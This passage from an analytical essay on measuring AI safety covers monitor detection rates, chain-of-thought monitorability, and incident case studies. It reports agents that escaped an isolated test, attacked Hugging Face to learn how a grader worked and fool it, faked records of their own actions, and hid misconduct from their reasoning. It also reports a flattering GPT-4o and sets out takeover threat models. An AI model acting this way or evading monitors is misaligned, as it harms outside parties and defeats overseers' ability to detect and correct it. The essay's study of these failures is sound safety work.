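Ten is a small count, so the 95% range for the number of failures the probes missed is about 100 to 370. If the later layers had also confirmed 300 failures among the sessions the probes flagged, the total would be about 500 failures and the probes' detection rate would be about 60%, with a 95% range of 45% to 76%.

If Layer 1 finds no failures in the 50,000 sessions, the rule of three still allows up to about 60 in the million, which is too loose a bound for the rarest failures. In the earlier example, the monitor caught nine serious failures and missed one. A 5% sample would have only a one in 20 chance of including the missed one. If the sample were clean, there could still be as many as 60 misses, so the evaluator would know only that the detection rate was between about 13% and 100%. Reviewing a larger share would narrow the range but take more resources,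 which is why developers use probes that need little compute in the first place.

The estimate will also be too low if Layer 1 misses some of the failures it reads. If neither layer can recognise a kind of failure, a larger sample won't reveal it. Having people read part of the sample would help catch the failures they can spot. The sample also can't measure what Layer 1 misses in the traffic that skips the probes. For internal traffic, OpenAI lists audits as a separate check.

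Another approach is to compare the monitor's flags with an independent record. *OpenAI how we monitor internal coding agents*, a LessWrong discussion of an earlier OpenAI monitor, includes the company's report that the monitor flagged everything employees had reported on their own, along with other cases. If there had been 30 such reports, the rule of three would put the monitor's miss rate for that kind of failure below about 10%. One reader objected that employee reports are a weak test because they don't show how well the monitor would catch attempts to evade it. Another replied that a model would first have to plan the evasion, and that monitors could probably read the plan. That reply is reasonable as long as models write their plans down, but employee reports can't show whether they do.

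Researchers can also apply the planted-fault method to real transcripts by inserting known failures. Apollo Research collects transcripts of coding agents and adds failures from a library of more than 40 types, some taken from real incidents and others from theoretical concerns such as scheming. Because the researchers know roughly where the failures are, they can calculate a detection rate for each type and compare monitors on the same material. As with other planted faults, monitors may perform differently on failures that occur naturally. The library also can't include a type of failure that nobody has thought of.

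OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. Monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on the smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna. However, the company acknowledges that the comparison partly reflects its tuning of the monitor's instructions for Sol.

### A replay and a live catch

The most widely reported of these tests used the record of the July incident. OpenAI ran the agents' recorded behaviour through its newer monitors, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment. In the real incident, the breach of Hugging Face's systems came more than 30 hours after the agents left. OpenAI believes the warning would have given its staff enough time to intervene.

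It would have been very strong evidence against the monitors if they had failed to flag the replayed incident. The alert they raised is much weaker evidence in their favour, because OpenAI expanded the system after this incident and knew what had happened. Suppose a generally good monitor would flag the replay 98% of the time, and a mediocre one improved by people who had studied the incident would flag it 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.2, which raises the probability that the monitor is good from 50% to 55%.

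A replay also doesn't test much of what has to work in live monitoring. It assumes coverage, but missing coverage was the problem in July. The recorded agents can't respond to an intervention, and nobody has to find the important alert among a day's false ones. OpenAI did the reconstruction itself, and Diario TI reports that no one has published an independent validation.

In September, a model reached the live internet during a training run in an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning of its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment.

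This is better evidence, because the monitor was switched on, it recognised an event whose details its builders did not have in advance, and somebody responded. It refutes the claim that the system can't catch an escape in time for people to act. It does not give a detection rate, because a monitor that catches only three escapes in ten will still catch some, and the company can publish only the escapes it knows about. The model had already reached the internet when the alarm went off, so the monitor limited the incident but did not prevent it.

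### Monitors at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's auto mode monitors Claude Code, its programming agent, and decides whether each action should go ahead. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* mentions a pilot in which Apollo red-teamed auto mode. A monitor that checks actions before they run can prevent harm that a later review could only report. But it must decide without seeing what the agent does next, and each false alarm interrupts someone's work.

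Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also published work on activation probes, which *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* compares. Both companies use probes, which need little compute, to screen traffic first and send doubtful cases to a language model. Anthropic's probes use activations from every layer of the model and classify the user's message together with the reply, to detect help with chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological weapons. Google DeepMind's probes use a single middle layer and classify only the user's message, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's probes did well in red-teaming, while Google DeepMind reported that existing jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method it tried.

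These results concern people who misuse a model. A probe that detects requests for weapons instructions may not detect an agent exceeding its authority during an ordinary task, so the results are only indirect evidence about monitoring agents for misalignment.

### Measuring how much the chain of thought helps

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The concept is useful because a low detection rate can result from a poor monitor or from a system that gives the monitor too little evidence. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposes using measurements of monitorability to check whether reading the chain of thought helps and how training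 changes it.

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI developed the best-known set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Their main measure is g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives as

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the detection rate, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that the monitor does not flag, or 1 minus the false-alarm rate. The score is the product of the two. A monitor that flags everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so it scores 0. One that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

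This score is a sensible way to compare models on a test where failures are common, but a poor guide to whether a monitor would be usable in practice. The monitor in the earlier example scores 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. Lowering its false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.001% would raise the score only to 0.900, but would cut the false alarms in a million sessions from about 10,000 to ten.

The first of Guan and colleagues' three kinds of test changes the prompt and checks whether the reasoning reveals the influence of the change. Suppose a model chooses answer B to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. When the prompt adds that a Stanford professor favours B, the figure rises to 60%. The hint has had an effect, but nobody can tell which of the B answers it caused, since the model might have chosen B anyway. At least (60 − 30) / 60, or half, of them must be due to the hint. The monitor therefore gets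 full marks for sensitivity if it reports the hint's influence in at least half of the B answers, whichever ones they are:

sensitivity = min(share of B answers flagged / minimum share caused by the hint, 1)

The hint could have caused a larger share of the B answers. It would have caused all of them if it also steered the model away from B in every run where the model would otherwise have chosen B. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) therefore calculates sensitivity twice, using a lower and an upper bound on this share. A monitor that flags half of the B answers has a sensitivity of 1 with the lower bound and 0.5 with the upper.

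A weak hint makes the test too easy. If the hint raises the share of B answers from 30% to 31%, flagging one in 31 B answers is enough for a full score. Guan and colleagues remove questions on which the hint had little effect, but *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that this can remove nearly all of them. In its tests of three versions of the model DeepSeek-R1, on average 16% to 24% of the questions in two of the datasets remained, and only 3% to 5% of those in a third. The remaining questions differed between models, so the scores did not compare the models on the same questions.

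The second kind of test uses problems with few possible solutions. To count the steps in a particular number sequence, for example, a model has to work out the intermediate values, so a monitor can look for them in the reasoning. These tests measure only sensitivity, and a model that uses a valid solution the designers overlooked is scored as failing to reveal its reasoning.

In the third kind, the outcome shows what the model did. In one example, a model gets a programming task with a length or running-time limit that the designers consider impossible to meet, so a pass counts as cheating. The critics found that some of the limits could be met. In one case, the reference solution had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a genuine solution in 93. In one version of the test, every run that passed had solved the problem honestly, so a monitor that correctly reported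 no cheating would have scored zero. On the tasks with length limits, the score changed by about 17 percentage points depending on what the critics counted as cheating.

They still consider this third kind the most useful because only it concerns misconduct. A model that readily mentions a professor's hint may be less open about sabotage. They would like a collection of real incidents to test monitors on, but doubt that companies would release one.

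Other researchers have tried to fill some of the gaps. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything. This comparison could show whether the chain of thought adds anything to the record of actions, the point Potts disputes. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tests whether a model has to reveal its reasons when a task is too hard to do without written reasoning. Its measure counts only cases where the model needed the reasoning to reach its answer, and monitoring could fail even in those cases, so a task's difficulty alone doesn't guarantee that a monitor will see what matters.

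### What raises or lowers monitorability

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several leading laboratories and independent groups, called the chain of thought a promising but fragile source of evidence. The main worry is that if a model loses reward in training whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to keep the misconduct out of its reasoning instead of stopping. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen agents do this.

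OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a training example triggers a monitor, and keeps the example in training. This preserves the monitor's value as evidence, but misconduct that earned a reward continues to earn it. Some pressure to avoid flags may still remain, because OpenAI tracks how often the monitors raise them during training and uses the results when deciding whether to continue or modify a run. If the company often chose changes that lowered the number of flags, the flags would slowly lose their value as evidence, like any test used for validation.

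*Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can make reasoning easier to monitor, although the gain depends on the training data. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) proposes rewarding a model directly for reasoning that carries information about its output beyond what the prompt gives. Training might still make some of the model's behavior harder to monitor, because it might replace one kind of information with another instead of only adding more.

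Developers may also accept less monitorable reasoning in exchange for other benefits. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives the example of process supervision, in which developers reward good reasoning steps as well as good answers. Process supervision might make models safer but their reasoning less reliable as evidence, and the brief allows that this could be the right choice.

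OpenAI has said that some of its newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, have more control over what their chain of thought reveals. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on that model's safety report, predicts that this will make monitoring less effective. A monitor's detection rate on an older model may therefore overstate how well it works on a newer one.

A model's design also limits how much a monitor can learn from its reasoning, because some designs allow longer chains of computation between written words. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* suggests that companies publish independently verified reports on how much unwritten reasoning their most capable models can do. The reports would cover internal prototypes, so outsiders could see a shift towards unwritten reasoning before models with that ability came into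 use.

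## Incidents and what they prove

An incident is a failure that has happened outside the conditions the system's developers planned for. It proves that the failure was possible with the safeguards then in place, and because the conditions were real, nobody has to argue that they were realistic. But an incident seldom shows how often the failure happens or which safeguard would have stopped it.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o

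In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Users complained that the model had become too eager to please, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

Most of the evidence before the release had looked good. OpenAI later said that its offline evaluations, which it runs without real users, had raised little concern. In A/B tests, where some users get the new version and others keep the old one, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some testers felt the model was slightly off, but their instructions were about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the A/B results persuaded OpenAI to go ahead.

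The A/B tests measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sound update has a 60% chance of doing well in such a test and a sycophantic one has an 80% chance. If we initially thought an update was 50% likely to be sound, a good result should lower that to 43%. A larger trial would only have measured the same preference more precisely.

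The testers' unease was better evidence. But to know how much weight it deserved, OpenAI would need a record of how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. People remember hunches that came true, so after an incident hunches look more reliable than they are.

OpenAI blamed several training changes it had made together. One used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believed that the changes had jointly weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the problem worse in some cases. This explanation is plausible, but the incident alone can't show how much each change contributed. Researchers would have to retrain the model with one change at a time to find out.

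OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy and began adding one after the rollback. An unsigned summary, *OpenAI's Latest Tech Report*, lists a new rule that qualitative signals of behavioural problems, such as testers' impressions, can block a release even when the measurements look good.

The incident showed that OpenAI's existing checks were not enough to keep a sycophantic model from the public. It is much weaker evidence about how many people encountered the behaviour. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If one in 100,000 of them had complained, there would have been 5,000 complaints, whether or not the other users noticed anything.

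### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident of July 2026 began in ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent receives software with a known weakness and has to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks without the safeguards that its customers' models have, to measure the agents' full ability.

The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face and partly compromised its production systems between 11 and 13 July. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the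 rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

The attack refuted several claims:

- OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment, but the agents got out of it.
- In early July, OpenAI had repaired the environment after an earlier breach and judged it safe to restart the tests. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.
- Anyone estimating the risk from thousands of separate runs might have treated them as independent. These runs shared discoveries and divided up the work.
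- GPT-5.6 Sol's training was not enough by itself to keep it from attacking an outside company.

The incident did not refute claims about OpenAI's products with all their safeguards in place. Afterward, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that such compromises can become more than 100 times rarer when the model has ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. This result deserves some weight because it comes from an experiment, not just an explanation after the fact. But OpenAI ran the experiment on its own models, and a reduction in agents working alone might not hold when hundreds of other agents are urging them on.

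### What the agents were after

The first account of the agents' motives needed correcting within a month. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, and might not have considered this cheating.

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and reached a different conclusion. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked so they could fool it.

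OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader. The agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they already had, so their metagaming led to an attack that gained them nothing.

The agents also knew they were exceeding their task. Many wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope, and a few refused to take part, but such doubts rarely changed what an agent did. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them did.

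The evidence about motives is weaker than the evidence about conduct. An AI classifier labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one label.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
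| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The classifier labeled studying the grader as the main motive for about 60 of the 100 agents and finding solutions as the main motive for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) emphasizes the search for solutions more. If the labels are right, at least 86 of the agents had both motives, so the two accounts differ mainly about which mattered more. The main motive affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions would not deter an agent that wanted to study the grader.

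### What the investigators could not establish

OpenAI limited the outside inquiry to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators therefore did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs.

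The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not question the research model because the company had blocked access to it. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident that they would have noticed it.

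In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also faked the record of some of their own actions, as experiments in fooling the grader. The investigators found only small, obvious fakes. Any more skilful ones would have been harder to find, and here again the search's chance of detecting them is unknown.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. A reader of the LessWrong copy of the investigation still found the terms far too restrictive, and wanted a neutral party to have the same access and editorial independence as US transport accident investigators.

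### Several causes at once

OpenAI identified four patterns in the models' behaviour: cheating for reward, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents. The isolation also had unknown flaws, no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning, and staff had not acted on earlier signs. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the company concluded this was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

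If the attack needed all of these conditions, removing any one of them would have prevented it. So the people responsible for each safeguard can truthfully say that a better version of theirs would have stopped it. But the incident can't show which safeguard would be most reliable against a different failure.

The best evidence for a particular cause includes a comparison. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Impossible tasks probably pushed agents towards cheating. But agents were also more likely to join the board when allowed more reasoning, and hard tasks take more reasoning. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving agents equal amounts of reasoning on solvable and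 impossible tasks.

OpenAI also found that agents probed their surroundings more and more during one training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded this probing. This supports the view that training strengthened the behaviour. However, the researchers had used hindsight to improve their search, and the increase in probing does not show that the attack depended on it.

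OpenAI's fixes address most of the suspected causes. It has tightened isolation and extended its monitoring of the chain of thought to evaluations like this one. It is also extending training that rewards agents for recognising a broken task and stopping, and is teaching them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. These measures, like the monitors that flagged a replay of the incident, were designed by people who knew what had happened, so they may work better against a repeat than against a new kind of incident.

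### Near misses and quiet periods

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several chances OpenAI had to learn of the problem earlier. Agents began leaving notes for one another during training in May. Later that month, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym but decided the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents brought down an internal service, and responders then discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it.

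A near miss is a failure that stops short of serious harm. It is evidence that a safeguard works only if that safeguard stopped the failure. Staff let the run continue after the alert of 27 June, so no safeguard was the reason the attack on Hugging Face happened two weeks later rather than that night.

Hindsight makes such signs look clearer than they were. Letting the run continue would have been an understandable mistake if OpenAI's staff had seen 1,000 similar alerts that year and 999 had been harmless, but much harder to defend if they had seen only five such alerts. Outsiders could judge a company's response more fairly if it published the number of alerts it dismissed.

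The repair of early July also shows how easily people can give a fix too much credit. Staff closed the known route to administrator control and rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. This was weak evidence that the repair had worked, because even if each attempt had a 40% chance of success, three independent attempts would all fail about 22% of the time. Agents got through on 8 July. The repair had removed one way out but hadn't changed the agents' tendency to look for others.

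A longer quiet period can mislead in the same way. Suppose a serious incident happens at random about once every six months. After a useless repair, the next three months still have a 61% chance of being quiet. If a good repair would guarantee quiet, three quiet months raise the probability that the repair works from 50% to only 62%. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the quiet period would have to last 18 months before a useless repair had only a 5% chance of being followed by it.

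Even 18 months without an incident would prove little if the dangerous activity had stopped. After the July incident, OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, shut down the research model and paused some of its training. Agents that aren't running can't escape, so a lack of incidents during the pause is no evidence that later agents are better aligned.

### What a count of incidents leaves out

Reports of incidents usually leave out the denominator, the number of occasions on which the failure could have happened.

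The Hugging Face investigation has unusually good numbers, but the rate of participation depends on which agents are counted. About 58% of the agents that used the message board joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% did. OpenAI did not publish the exact number of agents it launched, but if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% of them took part. The low figure describes how often agents went wrong in this test, and the high one describes how they behaved once they had joined the group, but neither describes how often agents would go wrong in ordinary use.

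Comparing counts from different years is harder still, because several things can change together:

reported incidents = uses × failure rate × share noticed × share disclosed

Suppose a company runs ten million agent tasks in one year, and one in 100,000 goes seriously wrong. It notices 20% of the 100 failures and discloses half of those, so the public hears of ten. The next year, it runs 40 million tasks at half the failure rate, notices 60% of the 200 failures and discloses them all. The public now hears of 120 incidents, twelve times as many as the year before, even though the failure rate has halved.

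California alleges 80 incidents in a lawsuit it brought in November 2026. Even if all 80 are confirmed, calculating a failure rate would require knowing what counted as an incident, how much activity produced them and how many others went unnoticed.

Companies also choose which incidents to disclose. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes a case that outsiders made public first. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from its edit history. On 5 September, the day after their report appeared, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

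A company might keep such a case quiet because it looks bad, or because nobody has decided what counts as reportable. OpenAI pointed to the second reason. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as saying it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing misalignment incidents. OpenAI promised a framework within weeks.

Reports under such a framework can provide good case evidence, especially about how a failure developed and who noticed it. They would be far more useful if they also included the number of comparable runs, the share of those runs that monitors covered, and the near misses that fell below the threshold for a full report. Without these figures, a company that reports more than its rivals will seem less safe, which gives it a reason to report less. The reporting rules also have to stay the same from year to year, or a change in the threshold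 will look like a change in the models.

### Are the methods failing, or is the process working?

One can read the 2026 incidents as proof that alignment methods are failing. Agents knew they were exceeding their task and continued. Training had rewarded some of them for similar conduct, and the behaviour persisted for two months before it reached another company's servers. A publicly available model also took part.

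On a more favourable reading, this is how a new technology becomes safer. The model mainly responsible in July was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The company investigated, gave outsiders access, published embarrassing details and changed its practices. When a model escaped from a training environment in September, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes.

OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that led to the discovery on 19 July, eight days after the attack began and three days after Hugging Face had announced a breach, so the July incident is a poor example of early detection. Users, not OpenAI's tests, exposed the sycophantic GPT-4o, and outside researchers revealed the wiki episode. The September incident is a better example of early detection, but it is only one case.

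The September case also supports both readings. The oversight method worked, since it caught the escape during the run, but the alignment method failed, because a well-aligned model would not have escaped. If future models keep trying to escape and monitors keep catching them, detection and repair will have improved without any improvement in alignment.

To find out whether alignment is improving, developers could give each new model the same kinds of impossible task, with the same tools and the same amount of reasoning, in an environment with no route to real systems. They would publish the share of runs in which the model did something it was not allowed to do. A steady fall would be evidence that alignment is improving, provided the models had not been trained on the tasks and did not recognise them as tests. A flat or rising share would mean that only containment had improved.

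For oversight, the useful figures are the time between the first sign of a failure and the response, and the share of incidents that the company found before anyone else did. Both figures should include incidents that later audits uncovered, because counting only the incidents caught quickly would make any monitor look fast.

The repairs also need to be tested. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether a developer's countermeasures would reliably address the root causes. Researchers could retrain a smaller model with and without the suspected rewards, then compare how often each version cheats on tasks it has not seen. If removing the rewards made no difference, OpenAI would have repaired the wrong thing, no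 matter how long it went without another incident.

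## Whether results on present systems carry over to more capable ones

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI could still shut down the model and study what it had done. Researchers can accept all the same measurements from such systems and still disagree about their implications for far more capable ones. Some think the measurements can't show whether a method will still work, because a system would misbehave in the way that matters most only when it could succeed. Others think capability will grow in small enough steps for people to test and correct their methods along the way.

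### The argument from the first decisive test

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the first argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, divides the future at the point where a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could kill everyone if it preferred to. The argument has six steps:

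1. At some point, AI systems will be able to overpower humanity.
2. People can safely test only systems that can't yet do so.
3. The earlier systems don't correctly see a realistic chance of taking over, and the later ones do.
4. Testers can't close this gap by staging an opportunity, because a system capable enough to take over could tell it from a real one.
5. Any inference from the earlier systems to the later ones therefore depends on a theory of how AI minds change, which nobody can test in the conditions that matter.
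6. If the theory is wrong, nobody will be left to correct it.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on results from present systems for more capable ones to making a co-worker called Bob dictator of a country after a trial as mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well in the town only because the townspeople can still throw him out.

This is a harder version of the problem of two models that give identical answers on every test, because the system's own lack of power now reveals that it is being tested, and testers can't safely give it more power.

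The fact that conditions will change is not enough to support the third step. Every spacecraft meets conditions its builders couldn't fully reproduce, and some work the first time. But an AI, unlike a spacecraft, could change its behaviour because it knows it has been deployed. The argument is much stronger if the AI already wants something its developers don't and is waiting for a chance to get it.

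Yudkowsky and Soares expect other changes too. A system's mind may change a great deal as it becomes superintelligent, and it may build successors that work differently inside. A method would then have to keep working through many changes at once. If there are ten changes and the method has an independent 90% chance of withstanding each, it has only a 35% chance of withstanding them all. Developers could improve the odds by using five such methods, any one of which would be enough. If the methods fail independently, the chance that at least one still works is about 88%. Most of that benefit would be lost if a single change defeated all five.

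The July incident is some evidence against the fourth step for present systems. Its agents were convinced that a grader was reading their transcripts when none existed, so capable models can still misjudge their situation badly. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this, because in their view a system that a fake weapon can fool differs from one that has built a real weapon and understands it in detail. Training the first system to leave the weapon alone would then be little evidence of how the second would behave.

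### Gradual change and evidence from scale

People who expect gradual change doubt that there will be one decisive day. Taking over would require several abilities, such as hacking and weapons design, which may arrive years apart. Developers also release a long series of models, each slightly more capable and trusted with slightly more. The early models would reveal a dangerous goal unless they hid it completely, wanted nothing they could get sooner, and were willing to let a later model achieve it.

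A model might also act early because it expected its developers to replace it, and preferred a poor chance of success now to no chance later. A defender of the first argument, commenting on the LessWrong post *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, grants that such early attempts may happen. But the commenter thinks a system that could confidently take over is in a very different position, because only such a system has a real incentive to defect. The commenter suspects that the remaining disagreement is "a brute difference in intuition".

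Part of this difference concerns two levels of capability, the one at which a scheming model can reliably hide and the one at which it could take over. If the first is close to the second, people can study schemers almost until the danger arrives. If it is far below, there will be a long period in which the problem exists and every test looks clean. Nobody knows either level. Lawfare's review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle: what happens before the first superhuman system, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

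Researchers can already measure whether methods still work on larger models, and the results are mixed. The training methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But one technique for weak-to-strong generalisation recovered 78% of the performance gap on small models and made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4. In *Sleeper Agents*, the planted fault survived safety training best in the largest models. So developers can't assume a method will carry over, even between systems that are all safe to test, though they can often find out by trying it.

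Gradualists also propose more realistic tests, in which a model seems to have a real chance to seize control. These tests are useful only while models believe the chance is real. If a model doesn't try to seize control, the result is convincing only if the testers have some independent evidence that the model believed it could succeed.

### Correcting a model after early signs

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), an essay by Samuel Bowman, sets out a plan for working by trial and error. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The plan is for early systems with roughly the ability of human experts, and it works as a loop:

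1. Developers train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless by existing methods.
2. They audit it several times during training, using many methods that are largely independent of one another.
3. If an audit finds a sign of misalignment, they look for the cause.
4. They rewind the training as far as necessary, change it, and try again.
5. When the signs have gone, they release the model and keep monitoring it. A serious warning sign sends them back to step 3.

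If the model keeps failing in the same way, the developers change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment seems out of reach.

The plan depends on two hypotheses. The first is that the loop will end after a fairly small number of rounds, which developers can observe directly. The second is that a model which gets through is very likely to be aligned. Yudkowsky and Soares dispute this second hypothesis, and a finished loop can't confirm it.

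Bowman defends the second hypothesis by arguing that a misaligned model would have to keep every hint of its intentions out of both its written reasoning and the internal features that people can read. It would also have to tell real opportunities from many artificial ones without being much more capable than the people checking its work. Bowman thinks that around six well-built checks would be enough to catch any plausible system of this kind, though he calls none of them reliable alone.

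He also reports that, by 2025, there were essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a fault that no test could catch would also be missing from the record unless it later did visible damage.

Repeating the loop can make the checks less reliable, as with any test used for validation. How strongly a pass indicates alignment also depends on how often training succeeds. Suppose aligned models always pass and 2% of misaligned ones also pass. A model that passes has a 93% chance of being aligned if one training attempt in five produces an aligned model, but only a 34% chance if one in 100 does. Bowman accepts that this makes the damage from repetition hard to estimate. He thinks developers with a full set of excellent checks might run the loop thousands of times without harm, but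 that with only two or three checks, a handful of rounds could be too many.

He wants researchers to test the checks by trying to build a deliberately misaligned model that passes all of them. If they succeed, the checks are inadequate, but failure is only indirect evidence of safety because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

The loop also works only if somebody acts on the warning signs. OpenAI's staff had several before the attack on Hugging Face and let the tests continue, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

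Bowman disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares less than he first appears to. He expects both hypotheses to become doubtful once systems are substantially better than people at reasoning, since such systems may find ways around the checks that no human attacker would think of. He hopes that by then aligned systems of about human ability will be doing much of the safety research. This would only postpone the first decisive test, because the methods those systems invent will still have to work on something more capable than anything they were tested on.

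### One falling failure rate, two predictions

Suppose developers run the same test on five generations of a model, and the failure rate falls from 8% to 4%, 2%, 1% and 0.5%. A gradualist would expect the rate to halve again, to about 0.25% for the sixth generation, with a similar improvement in deployment. Someone persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares would also expect about 0.25% on the test, either because the methods work on weak systems or because the models are getting better at recognising what testers want. Since both views predict nearly the same results, the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1, and the series hardly helps to decide which is right.

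Their predictions separate only when a model becomes able to succeed at a takeover. The gradualist expects the low rate to continue, and the other side thinks the earlier rates say almost nothing about it. Waiting for that observation would defeat the purpose of testing. Some earlier observations should also divide them, though less cleanly:

| What researchers could measure | If correction keeps pace | If clean tests mostly reflect hiding or weakness |
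|---|---|---|
| Misconduct when a model thinks it is likely to succeed, compared with when it thinks it will be caught | Falls in both cases | Falls mainly where the model expects to be caught |
| Auditors' detection rate for planted goals in successive models | Holds steady, or declines slowly enough to forecast | Drops sharply once models can hide |
| Failures in a new generation | Mostly known kinds, at rates forecast beforehand | Often new kinds that nobody had listed |
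| Repairs made to an earlier generation | Usually still work | Often need replacing after a jump in ability |

Researchers could test the first row in a sealed environment by varying a forbidden action's apparent chance of success. A model that misbehaves only when success looks likely is much closer to the system Yudkowsky and Soares describe than one that misbehaves at random.

Suppose a gradualist gives an 80% chance that auditors will still find most planted goals three generations from now, and a critic gives 30%. If the auditors succeed, someone who thought the two views equally likely should raise their confidence in the gradualist's view from 50% to 73%. If the auditors fail, that confidence should fall to 22%. Good results would make the final step look smaller, but a critic could still reasonably say that nobody had taken it. Bad results would immediately damage the case for correction,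 since they would show it failing on systems that people can still control.

### Testing the training process in many worlds

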